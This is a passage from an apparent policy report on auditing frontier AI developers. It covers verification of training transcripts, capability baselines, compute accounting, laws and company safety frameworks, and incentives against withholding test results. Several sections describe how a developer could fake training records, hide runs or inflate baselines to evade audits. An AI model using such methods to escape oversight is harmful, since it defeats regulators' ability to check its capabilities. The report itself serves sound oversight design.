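Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. A chip that records a hash every ten days on average has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month. Shavit calculates that for a 90% chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 if the run uses 10²⁵ calculations. They would have to check only 60 a year if the run is about 13 times larger, because a larger run occupies more chips.

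This was a design, and Shavit did not build it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates the approach as "requires R&D".

Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much compute as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that takes less. A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than other text, and this advantage fades as training continues. Each checkpoint should therefore do best on the data that the transcript places just before it.

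Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and on Pythia models with up to a billion. It exposed transcripts that joined the start of one training run to the end of another. This matters for baselines because a developer might present a weak checkpoint from an unrelated run as an early version of its current model. They acknowledge that a developer could still add a modest amount of secret data to a few parts of the run without being caught.

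They also require the developer to derive the model's starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the data. Changing a single item changes the whole order, which makes it hard to invent a second data set that leads to the same model. But this works only if the developer has the data before training. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent gain in capabilities.

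### Repeating parts of the training

Xia and colleagues' system, ReplayAudit, checks a transcript by repeating a random sample of training steps. The auditor draws the sample only after the developer has sealed its records with hashes, then loads the checkpoint before each sampled step and repeats the training from there.

They tried it on a model with 7 billion weights, which they trained further for 100 steps. They planted a false loss figure, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the recorded update size was zero but the auditor calculated 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, and the training took 363 seconds.

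A small sample can miss rare tampering. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the sample has a 5% chance of including an altered step when only one was altered, and a 41% chance when ten were. ReplayAudit therefore concentrates on steps with unusual loss figures or update sizes. On a smaller model, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the learning rate had been changed, but increased it by 38% where updates had been skipped. These comparisons assumed that the auditor knew how many altered steps would look unusual, which a real auditor would not know.

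Training is difficult to repeat exactly because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips use different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every calculation while training a model with 1.6 billion weights, so anyone can repeat any single step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The training took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips.

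*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the work by recording a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeating only occasional steps. Its practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with recording software on its own machines, an assumption an auditor may not want to make.

| Work | Largest model in the cost figure | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million weights | 1.3% of the training computation, without repeating any steps |
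| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights, further training only | 13% to 50% more time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | About five times the usual cost |

These figures are not directly comparable, because Choi and colleagues' figure covers the auditor's checks, while the others cover the developer's training. A developer of a leading model would probably refuse to pay five times as much for training, and Shavit expects much less resistance to a 1% overhead than to a 20% one.

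Transcripts also take up far more space than occasional snapshots. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps over about 81,000 steps, or roughly 810 checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, storing that many checkpoints at 14 terabytes each would cost $2.7 million a year at the earlier price.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to save storage space. After each pass through the training data, the developer registers a hash tree of the checkpoints. A random draw then picks which parts of the run to check, and the developer deletes the checkpoints from the rest. This is enough to verify the training, but the auditor can no longer test the capabilities of the deleted checkpoints. An auditor who wants baselines should therefore exempt the scheduled snapshots from deletion.

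### Trade secrets and theft

A capability test reveals much less to the auditor than a check of the training does. The auditor can send tasks to a snapshot on the company's own machines and see only the answers. In ReplayAudit, the auditor has to see the weights and the training data to repeat training steps. Choi and colleagues' method also requires the developer to disclose both.

Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the auditor only hashes, then loads the matching files into the cluster, and only the result of the check leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" for rival governments. It may be easier for a company and an auditor in the same country, who can also rely on contracts and courts.

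Even one figure per model can be sensitive, as Pachocki noted about OpenAI's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). An auditor could keep the scores private and publish only, for example, whether the gain alarm is on.

Theft is harder to deal with. Hashes and proofs of retention require no new copies, since the file stays with the developer. The developer can also encrypt the snapshot, keep it offline and divide the key among several people. But somebody has to decrypt it for every test, and a backup is one more copy to protect. Theft matters less once freely available models are as capable as the snapshot. The developer could then delete the snapshot, but the auditor could no longer run new tests on it.

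### Training runs that nobody declared

A developer that hides a whole training run will not register any snapshots from it, so the auditor has to examine chip use to find the run. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a record of what its chips did and inspectors verify part of it. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip time was too short for a large training run.

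This requires almost complete records. By Shavit's figures, a run of 10²⁵ calculations would take a single H100 chip about 115,000 days at full speed. An owner of 100,000 such chips has 3 million chip-days each month. The run would use less than 4% of them, so the owner would have to account for more than 96% of its chip time to rule out such a run.

The auditor also needs to know about all the chips. Shavit points out that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that some chips would have to be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling. Training an existing model further can take much less computing power than the original run, so it is easier to hide in the computing that the auditor can't account for.

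Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they review need years of research, but they think physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. An auditor inside a company can already compare the chips' usage records with the list of registered snapshots and ask staff about any large job without a registered snapshot.

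## What laws and company policies require about early testing

Auditors can compare an old model with a new one only if the developer tested or kept the old one. For each law, code and company policy, they can ask whether the developer must test a model before release, whether it must test at any earlier point, whether the results must reach somebody outside the company, and whether the developer must keep the weights.

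### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to comply with the Act in some other way.

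The code requires two levels of testing. The developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market, normally with help from outside evaluators. It must also run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of computing power, a stage of development or a widening of access. The developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in a safety framework, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. According to Kennedys, a law firm, the developer must reassess the framework at least every 12 months.

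A developer that sets a trigger at every doubling of computing power will produce a good series of baselines. But the code does not specify how far apart triggers must be, so a developer can set just a few, spaced too widely to produce such a series.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that includes its evaluation results. The developer must keep a detailed description of the evaluations for ten years after release. An auditor in 2030 could therefore look up a 2026 score and see how the developer obtained it, but could not run a 2030 test on the 2026 model unless the developer had chosen to keep the weights.

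The code also gives developers a reason to measure a good baseline. A new model can qualify for lighter duties if it is at least as safe as an earlier reference model, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks. To claim this, the developer needs sound results for the reference model. But the developer also benefits if the new model scores low, so the AI Office has to check that the developer tried as hard to elicit the new model's abilities as the old one's.

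According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Those older models would make useful baselines, but developers may have retired some of them by then. The Act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, because its main duties apply to models on the EU market.

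### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 and deals mainly with disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover risks from internal use. The law does not prescribe specific tests or testing dates, so a developer's duties depend largely on its own framework.

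Every developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Steptoe, another law firm, says the report includes risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries need not include scores, so the state may learn that an assessment took place without getting a usable baseline.

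Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the removed information for five years. This requirement could preserve an early score that the public never saw.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law.

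Davis Polk summarise the final duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk documents and reporting safety incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules under the Act, so it might be able to restore some of the lost record keeping.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and Anthropic handles its legal duties under SB 53 in a separate document. The current version, which took effect in July 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must include evaluation results for every released model and for internal models that are significantly riskier than those in earlier reports.

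Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model significantly raises the risk of misalignment or automated research, even if staff began using the model earlier. If staff start using a model on 1 April and Anthropic reaches that decision on 1 June, the analysis is due on 1 July. It might then describe a model that had been in use for three months, with no earlier score. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviews before internal deployment, and those reviews could supply the earlier score if they include a fixed test.

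Older versions of the policy tied testing more closely to training. From October 2024, Anthropic had to do a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. It also had to do one after six months of improvements made after pretraining. A hundredfold increase in effective computing power would have required at least three assessments. The 2026 policy has no such interval.

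Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

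A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research, which depends partly on the pace of progress. That pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, double the pace means 81-fold growth in a year, as much as two normal years would bring.

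The baseline leaves out periods with significant AI help, so a speed-up caused by AI cannot raise the threshold for the next alarm. But Anthropic decides, using its own records, when AI's contribution became significant.

The threshold also covers progress that Anthropic only expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Including forecasts allows an earlier warning, but an auditor can't check a forecast until there is a score to compare it with.

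### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, covers frontier models before release. It also covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI runs automated tests often and reserves more thorough ones for models that may be near a threshold. It publishes its findings when it releases a model.

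The highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework uses the pace of progress in 2024 as its baseline, so later speed-ups can't change it. A model can cross the threshold by producing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, if the faster pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. To check this, an auditor would need OpenAI's 2024 records and a definition of a generational improvement.

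The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar but vaguer threshold. A model reaches it if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates". The framework doesn't define how much faster or which years to compare against, so two auditors could agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

Google DeepMind tests its frontier models regularly. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company reviews its safety before release. If that capability is automated AI research, it also reviews large internal deployments. The first version of its safety framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Like Anthropic, the company has since moved away from fixed intervals.

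### The answers side by side

| Instrument | Test before release? | Any earlier test? | Do results reach an outsider? | Must the weights be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | At trigger points the developer chooses | Yes, the AI Office | No, only test records, for 10 years |
| California's SB 53 | As the developer's framework provides | As the framework provides for internal use | Summaries to the public and the state | No, only redacted information, for 5 years |
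| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | To the public and the state | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, for significantly more capable models | Within 30 days of finding a riskier internal model | Published reports, sometimes an outside review | Not under this policy |
| OpenAI | Yes | For some internal agents | Published findings | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Regularly, at no fixed interval | Published findings, and governments in serious cases | No |

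The largest gap is in the table's last column, because none of the laws or policies listed requires a developer to keep a snapshot. The closest is Anthropic's separate, voluntary promise to keep the weights of released models and those in significant internal use, which does not mention checkpoints from earlier in training.

The dates of early tests are also mostly up to the developer. Suppose a company finishes pretraining a model in January, gives it to staff in March, trains it further until August and releases it in September. A rule tied to release guarantees only the September score. The auditor can compare that score with the previous release's, but cannot tell whether any gain came before or after March, or how capable the model was while staff were using it.

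None of these laws or policies requires developers to give successive models the same test either. A developer could comply every time and still produce scores that nobody can compare across models.

### Bills and proposals of late 2026

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards for developers to meet in advance. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. This would guarantee that an outsider examines each model, though possibly late. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and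 let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes some of the same measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that laws should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that developers would have to assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. This would supply the early measurement that current rules do not guarantee. Parekh compares the evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. The evaluators could check an early test while it was running, rather than relying on the developer's account a year later.

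Amodei also wants developers to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Auditors could use either period to test the model and store a snapshot, although many outside evaluations need more than 14 days.

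Companies have also made voluntary promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of a White House accord in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The proposal suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which the researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Parekh notes that OpenAI names no enforcer, whereas Amodei wants an agency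 that can stop a training run.

### Why a cap on growth needs a starting value

A limit can apply to a model's capability level or to its growth. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds. Limits on capability level require a test and a decision about which level is dangerous, but they don't require an earlier score.

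A cap on growth is different. If it allows g points of progress a year, the highest permitted score after t years is

S₀ + g × t

where S₀ is the starting value. An error in S₀ shifts every later limit by the same amount.

Suppose the cap is 10 points a year. On the starting date, a company's best released model scores 60 and its best internal model scores 66. If the regulator uses the released model as the baseline, the company has already used 6 of its 10 points and can gain only 4 more that year. If the regulator uses the internal model, the company can go up to 76. The company therefore has a reason to reveal its best model and elicit its full ability, the opposite of its incentive under a level alarm. It also has a reason to inflate the baseline score, for example by training on the test questions.

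If the cap is a multiple of past pace, the starting value is a rate of change, and choosing it matters even more. A rule that held OpenAI to its past pace would let its pretraining loss fall by 0.044 over two years if the reference period came before the trend bent in February 2026, and by 0.312 if it came after.

OpenAI's phrase "relative to people" suggests human performance as the reference, but this doesn't work directly with perplexity. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people did worse than even a fairly small version of GPT-3. Companies would have to agree either to use some model's perplexity as the reference or on a way to convert perplexity into human terms.

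Only the developers could currently supply the starting value, because they hold the loss records and the unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic also measured their losses on different texts, so their published figures don't provide a common starting point. An outside body could keep one secret text, have every company run its best model on it in the same week, and require a snapshot of each model. Embedded evaluators could confirm that each company had used its best model. A new company with no record would need a common limit instead of a company-specific one.

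Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a starting value measured then would be about 21 points higher than one measured when the Act became law. Companies would also have a reason to speed up gains before the starting date. Congress could prevent this by choosing a date in the past, but only if companies had kept snapshots from that date.

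### Developers' objections to earlier testing

Developers can object that frequent testing costs too much and produces poor results. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to its policy's changelog, the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods.

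This is a good argument against a full evaluation every three months, but not against a light one. A light test of 660 questions, at 50,000 tokens each, uses 33 million tokens, which at $10 per million costs $330 per checkpoint, plus staff time. The EU code already distinguishes light tests from full ones. If the developer also stores a snapshot, it can put off the expensive elicitation until somebody needs it.

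Confidentiality is a more serious concern, and access has narrowed even inside Anthropic. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with everyone who has regular clearance. But a developer can still take a measurement and limit who sees it. It can record a score, register a commitment to it, and show it only to an embedded evaluator or a regulator. California similarly lets developers redact published information but requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years.

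Developers can also argue that early checkpoints are too immature to test. A model fresh from pretraining may not follow instructions, and it may score low only because it has not yet learned to answer in the right format. If an auditor compared that score with a finished model's, the gains from ordinary post-training would look like a capability jump. The auditor can avoid this by comparing models at the same stage of training, or by giving each early checkpoint the same brief extra training before the test. Some checkpoints will still be too unstable to give a useful score, and for those, requiring a snapshot makes more sense than requiring a test.

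A company that voluntarily tests early may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping its promise to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what competitors do. Legally requiring every frontier developer in a country to test early would remove most of this disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against companies abroad.

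## How auditors should treat a refusal to measure

As long as developers can choose their own test dates and delete old models, auditors will encounter companies that have no baseline or won't share one. The right conclusion depends partly on why the baseline is missing, which the company knows and the auditor often doesn't. Economists have studied the same problem in sellers who don't disclose the quality of their goods.

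### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that may hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later, but may say nothing. A seller with three apples could have promised "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits whatever the seller says, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

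The same reasoning applies to baselines. Suppose every AI company has a June score, and their true gains since June are spread evenly between 0 and 40 points. If auditors assume that a silent company made the average gain of 20 points, every company that gained less will publish its June score. The companies still silent gained 30 points on average. Once auditors assume that figure instead, companies that gained less than 30 publish too, then those that gained less than 35, and so on until only a company that gained the full 40 points has nothing to lose by staying silent.

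Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for salesmen and regulated firms, provided that communicating does not itself put them at a disadvantage and the listener can detect any withholding. Neither condition holds reliably in AI audits. Developers say publishing their figures helps competitors, and outsiders often can't tell whether a score exists.

The "worst" missing score also depends on the alarm. For a level alarm, it is the highest score that fits the evidence, and for a gain alarm, the lowest. An auditor who assumes the worst may therefore have to assume different June scores for different alarms.

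### When the score may not exist

Grossman's argument weakens if some sellers have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not change their company's earnings. One answer is that a manager with bad news can hide among managers who have no news. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, explains and extends this answer.

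Suppose only 75 of 100 AI companies tested their June models, and auditors can't tell which. The 25 companies without a score gained 20 points on average. Of the 75 with a score, the 25 with the largest gains rose by more than 26.7 points, and by 33.3 on average. If those 25 withhold their scores, the 50 companies that publish nothing have an average gain of 26.7 points. Publishing then makes a company look better only if it gained less than that average, so no company has a reason to change its decision.

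| Share of companies that tested | Largest gain any company reveals | Share of silent companies hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 points | 29% |
| 75% | 27 points | 50% |
| 90% | 30 points | 68% |
| 99% | 36 points | 90% |
| 100% | 40 points | No one gains by hiding |

Even when 90% of companies test, about a third of the silent ones have nothing to hide. If auditors raised the 15-point gain alarm for every silent company in the 75% case, they would wrongly flag roughly nine of the 50, all of them companies that never tested.

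When a score is missing, it is therefore most useful for an auditor to learn whether anybody ran the test. Testing logs or staff interviews may show this without revealing the score. Once auditors can tell which companies have a score, a company's refusal to disclose one again suggests that the score is bad.

Penalties for withholding do not reliably increase disclosure. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller whom investigators catch withholding bad news pays the buyer damages proportional to the overpayment. Buyers who expect these damages pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. This makes silence more attractive, so over a wide range, larger damages lead to less disclosure. This holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment. If investigators catch one withholder in five, damages have to exceed five times the overpayment before a seller with bad news does better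 by disclosing it. Customers of an AI company might similarly worry less about a missing baseline if their contracts promised compensation for hidden jumps.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If a regulator orders companies to publish whatever they know, a company can avoid having bad news to publish by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms gather less information under such an order.

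Suppose a test costs a developer $0.5 million. It has a 70% chance of a reassuring result, which brings in $2 million in extra sales if the developer publishes it, and a 30% chance of an alarming one, which costs the developer $6 million if it comes out. For simplicity, assume that silence costs nothing.

- If the developer may hide a bad result, the test brings in 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 = $0.9 million on average, so it tests.
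- If it must publish either result, the test brings in 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = −$0.9 million, so it doesn't test.

A duty to disclose test results makes silence less suspicious. Polinsky and Shavell point out that consumers who know firms must reveal their results take silence to mean that a firm has none, so they assume an average risk rather than a high one. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that this can stop a seller from running even a free test, in which case the public loses the favorable results too.

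Economists disagree about how much this matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that sellers who may withhold bad results spend too much on gathering information, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. Polinsky and Shavell find that society can be better off with or without such a requirement. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that the requirement works less well when owners know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers usually do, because they have seen the loss curve and used the model before anyone runs a formal evaluation.

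All these objections apply to mandatory disclosure when testing is optional. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require disclosure, because firms could no longer avoid disclosure by not testing. This is the main argument for requiring measurement. An AI regulator would set the test dates and the minimum effort, then require the company to report the result to an outside party.

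Required tests always leave gaps, however. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Similarly, an AI developer required to run a fixed biology test could miss a new ability in hacking. Also requiring a snapshot of the model reduces this problem, because a later auditor can choose the test.

Strict liability would be another solution. If firms pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, buyers don't need to know the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect in Polinsky and Shavell's model. But strict liability helps little with a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

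### A default rule with numbers

A default rule sets out in advance what an auditor or regulator will assume if a required measurement doesn't exist. The simplest version assumes that the model has crossed the threshold. Let L be what crossing costs the developer, for example in delays and extra safeguards. Let c be the cost of the test and p the developer's own estimate of the chance of crossing. Measuring costs c + pL on average, and refusing costs L, so measuring pays if

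c + pL < L, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

If a test costs $0.5 million and crossing the threshold costs $10 million, the developer should measure whenever it thinks the chance it has crossed is below 95%.

| Chance of crossing | Cost of measuring | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0 million | $10 million | Measure |
| 50% | $5.5 million | $10 million | Measure |
| 90% | $9.5 million | $10 million | Measure |
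| 100% | $10.5 million | $10 million | Refuse |

Without the rule, developers would have no financial reason to measure. The rule also makes a refusal informative, because a developer that understands the rule and still refuses probably expects to cross the threshold.

A developer that is sure its model will cross the threshold still refuses to measure, because the test would cost $0.5 million and the safeguards would be the same either way. But without the test, the auditor doesn't learn how far the model is above the threshold and has no baseline for the next model. A surcharge on refusing, set higher than the cost of the test, removes the incentive to refuse. With a surcharge of $1 million, refusing costs $11 million, and even a developer that is certain to cross saves money by measuring.

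The next audit can have the same effect as a surcharge. Suppose a missing June score also sets off December's gain alarm by default, at a cost of $4 million, while the alarm has only a 50% chance of going off for a developer with a June score. Refusing in June then costs $14 million in total, and measuring costs $12.5 million even for a developer that is sure to cross in June.

The default also has to be severe enough. Suppose crossing a second, higher threshold costs $50 million, and a developer thinks its model has a 40% chance of having crossed only the lower threshold and a 40% chance of having crossed both. Measuring costs $24.5 million on average. If auditors assume that an unmeasured model has crossed only the lower threshold, the developer will refuse to measure and pay $10 million. If they assume it has crossed both, the developer will measure. To avoid punishing harmless models,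 auditors should assume that a model has crossed the highest threshold that other evidence doesn't rule out.

A default rule can't get a developer to take a measurement that is no longer possible. If a developer deleted its June model before anyone announced the rule, assuming the worst in December penalizes the developer without changing what it did in June. Regulators should therefore announce the rule before the measurement is due, and use gentler assumptions for gaps that predate the announcement.

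### Polluted water in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania has a rule of this kind for gas drillers. When a homeowner's water is found to be polluted near a new gas well, the driller may say the water was already bad, and often only a test from before the drilling could confirm or disprove this. Act 13 of 2012 presumes that the driller is responsible. *Presumptive Liability for Pollution of Water Supplies During Well Plugging*, a Q&A from Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection, quotes the terms.

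For unconventional wells, such as those drilled into shale, the presumption covers water supplies up to 2,500 feet from the vertical part of the well. It lasts for 12 months after the driller last drilled, completed, stimulated or altered the well. For other oil and gas wells, the limits are 1,000 feet and six months. A driller that can't rebut the presumption must restore or replace the water supply.

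The driller of an unconventional well has five defences, and any one is enough:

1. A survey from before the drilling or alteration shows that the pollution already existed.
2. The landowner refused to let the driller carry out the survey.
3. The water supply is more than 2,500 feet away.
4. The pollution came after the 12 months had ended.
5. Something other than the gas well caused it.

Under draft guidance from Pennsylvania DEP (2017), a driller that relies on a landowner's refusal to allow a survey should show that it warned the landowner, by certified mail or in person, that refusing could weaken a later claim. An independent laboratory has to carry out the survey.

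Some evidence suggests that such a rule leads to more testing. Boyer, Swistock and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Marcellus Gas Drilling on Rural Drinking Water Supplies*, studied 233 private water wells under an earlier 1984 law, whose presumption covered only 1,000 feet. Drillers had tested more than 90% of the water wells within that distance, about 41% of those more than 3,000 feet away, and 10% of those beyond 5,000 feet. Boyer and colleagues attribute the drop in testing partly to the end of the presumption.

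The sample was not random, and most owners could join only if they already had a test from before the drilling, so testing was probably less common across the state than in the sample. Drillers also have other reasons to test the nearest water first. Still, the steep fall in testing with distance is what one would expect if the presumption mattered.

The study also found weaknesses that an AI rule could avoid. The law didn't say which substances to test for. Bromide later rose in some wells, and Boyer and colleagues recommended adding it to a standard list. Owners reported that drillers' own employees had collected 6% of the industry samples, although the law required an independent collector. About 8% of owners never received their results. More than a quarter of all owners had tests from both the driller and a laboratory they hired themselves, which suggests some didn't trust the driller's.

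A driller has a reason to test the water first because it may already be bad. About 40% of the water wells failed at least one safety standard before any drilling. Suppose a survey costs $1,000, replacing a water supply costs $50,000, and there is a 40% chance that the survey would clear the driller of a later complaint. The survey is then worth its cost if the chance of a complaint is above 5%. An AI developer has a similar interest in proving that an ability is old, because an ability the June model already had can't be part of a jump since June.

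The presumption covers only the activities the law lists. Pennsylvania DEP says the presumption doesn't apply to pollution from plugging a well, although the state can still order a repair under its general powers. An AI rule that covered only pretraining would have a similar gap, since a developer could add an ability in later training.

### Missed drug tests

Anti-doping authorities deal with people who avoid being measured. Under the World Anti-Doping Code that took effect in 2021, top athletes in a registered testing pool must say where they will be for one hour of every day. An athlete who isn't there when a tester comes has missed a test. Three missed tests or failures to give accurate whereabouts within 12 months count as a violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive. The ban is two years, which a tribunal can reduce to one if the athlete was less at fault.

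An athlete who refuses a drug test or deliberately evades a tester normally faces a four-year ban, the same as for intentional doping. The simplest default rule likewise penalizes a refusal about as much as a failure.

Athletes have lost seasons under the whereabouts rule without any proof that they doped. In 2020 the American sprinter Christian Coleman, then the 100-metre world champion, received a two-year ban. The Court of Arbitration for Sport cut it to 18 months, but Coleman still missed the Tokyo Olympics. The case shows that the authorities enforce the rule against stars, but it doesn't show how many athletes the rule deters.

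Allowing two missed tests a year protects honest developers from being punished for accidents. Suppose an AI developer has to test a checkpoint every month, and technical faults cause it to miss 5% of its tests at random. Punishing developers for a single miss would affect 46% of such developers each year, while punishing them only after three would affect 2%. But a dishonest developer could use the two allowed misses to hide its two worst months. A regulator could prevent this by excusing a miss only if the developer had stored a snapshot that month.

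The athlete biological passport tracks blood measurements, such as haemoglobin, over several years, and it can handle a missing baseline. When an athlete has no record, the limits for a normal result come from other athletes' measurements. Each new sample shifts the limits towards that athlete's own normal range. Experts review any result outside the limits, and the record can support a ban without a positive drug test.

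An AI auditor could set limits for a new company in the same way. Suppose companies' normal levels, adjusted for the industry's trend, have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each company's scores vary around its own level with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows how wide the limits must be to flag only 1% of ordinary results.

| Earlier scores from the company | Limits around the expected score |
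|---|---|
| None | 23 points either way |
| 1 | 14 points either way |
| 4 | 11 points either way |
| Very many | 10 points either way |

A single early score brings most of the benefit. Without one, the company could jump by 20 points and stay within the limits. The method also assumes that the company resembles the others and that its first score is honest. A company whose jump came before monitoring started would have a false baseline, much like an athlete who was already doping when the passport began.

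### A graded response

Suppose the earlier company, whose models scored 20 last December and 62 this December, says it has no June score. The auditor can respond in stages, rather than ignoring this or assuming the worst, and can stop as soon as the missing score no longer affects the conclusion.

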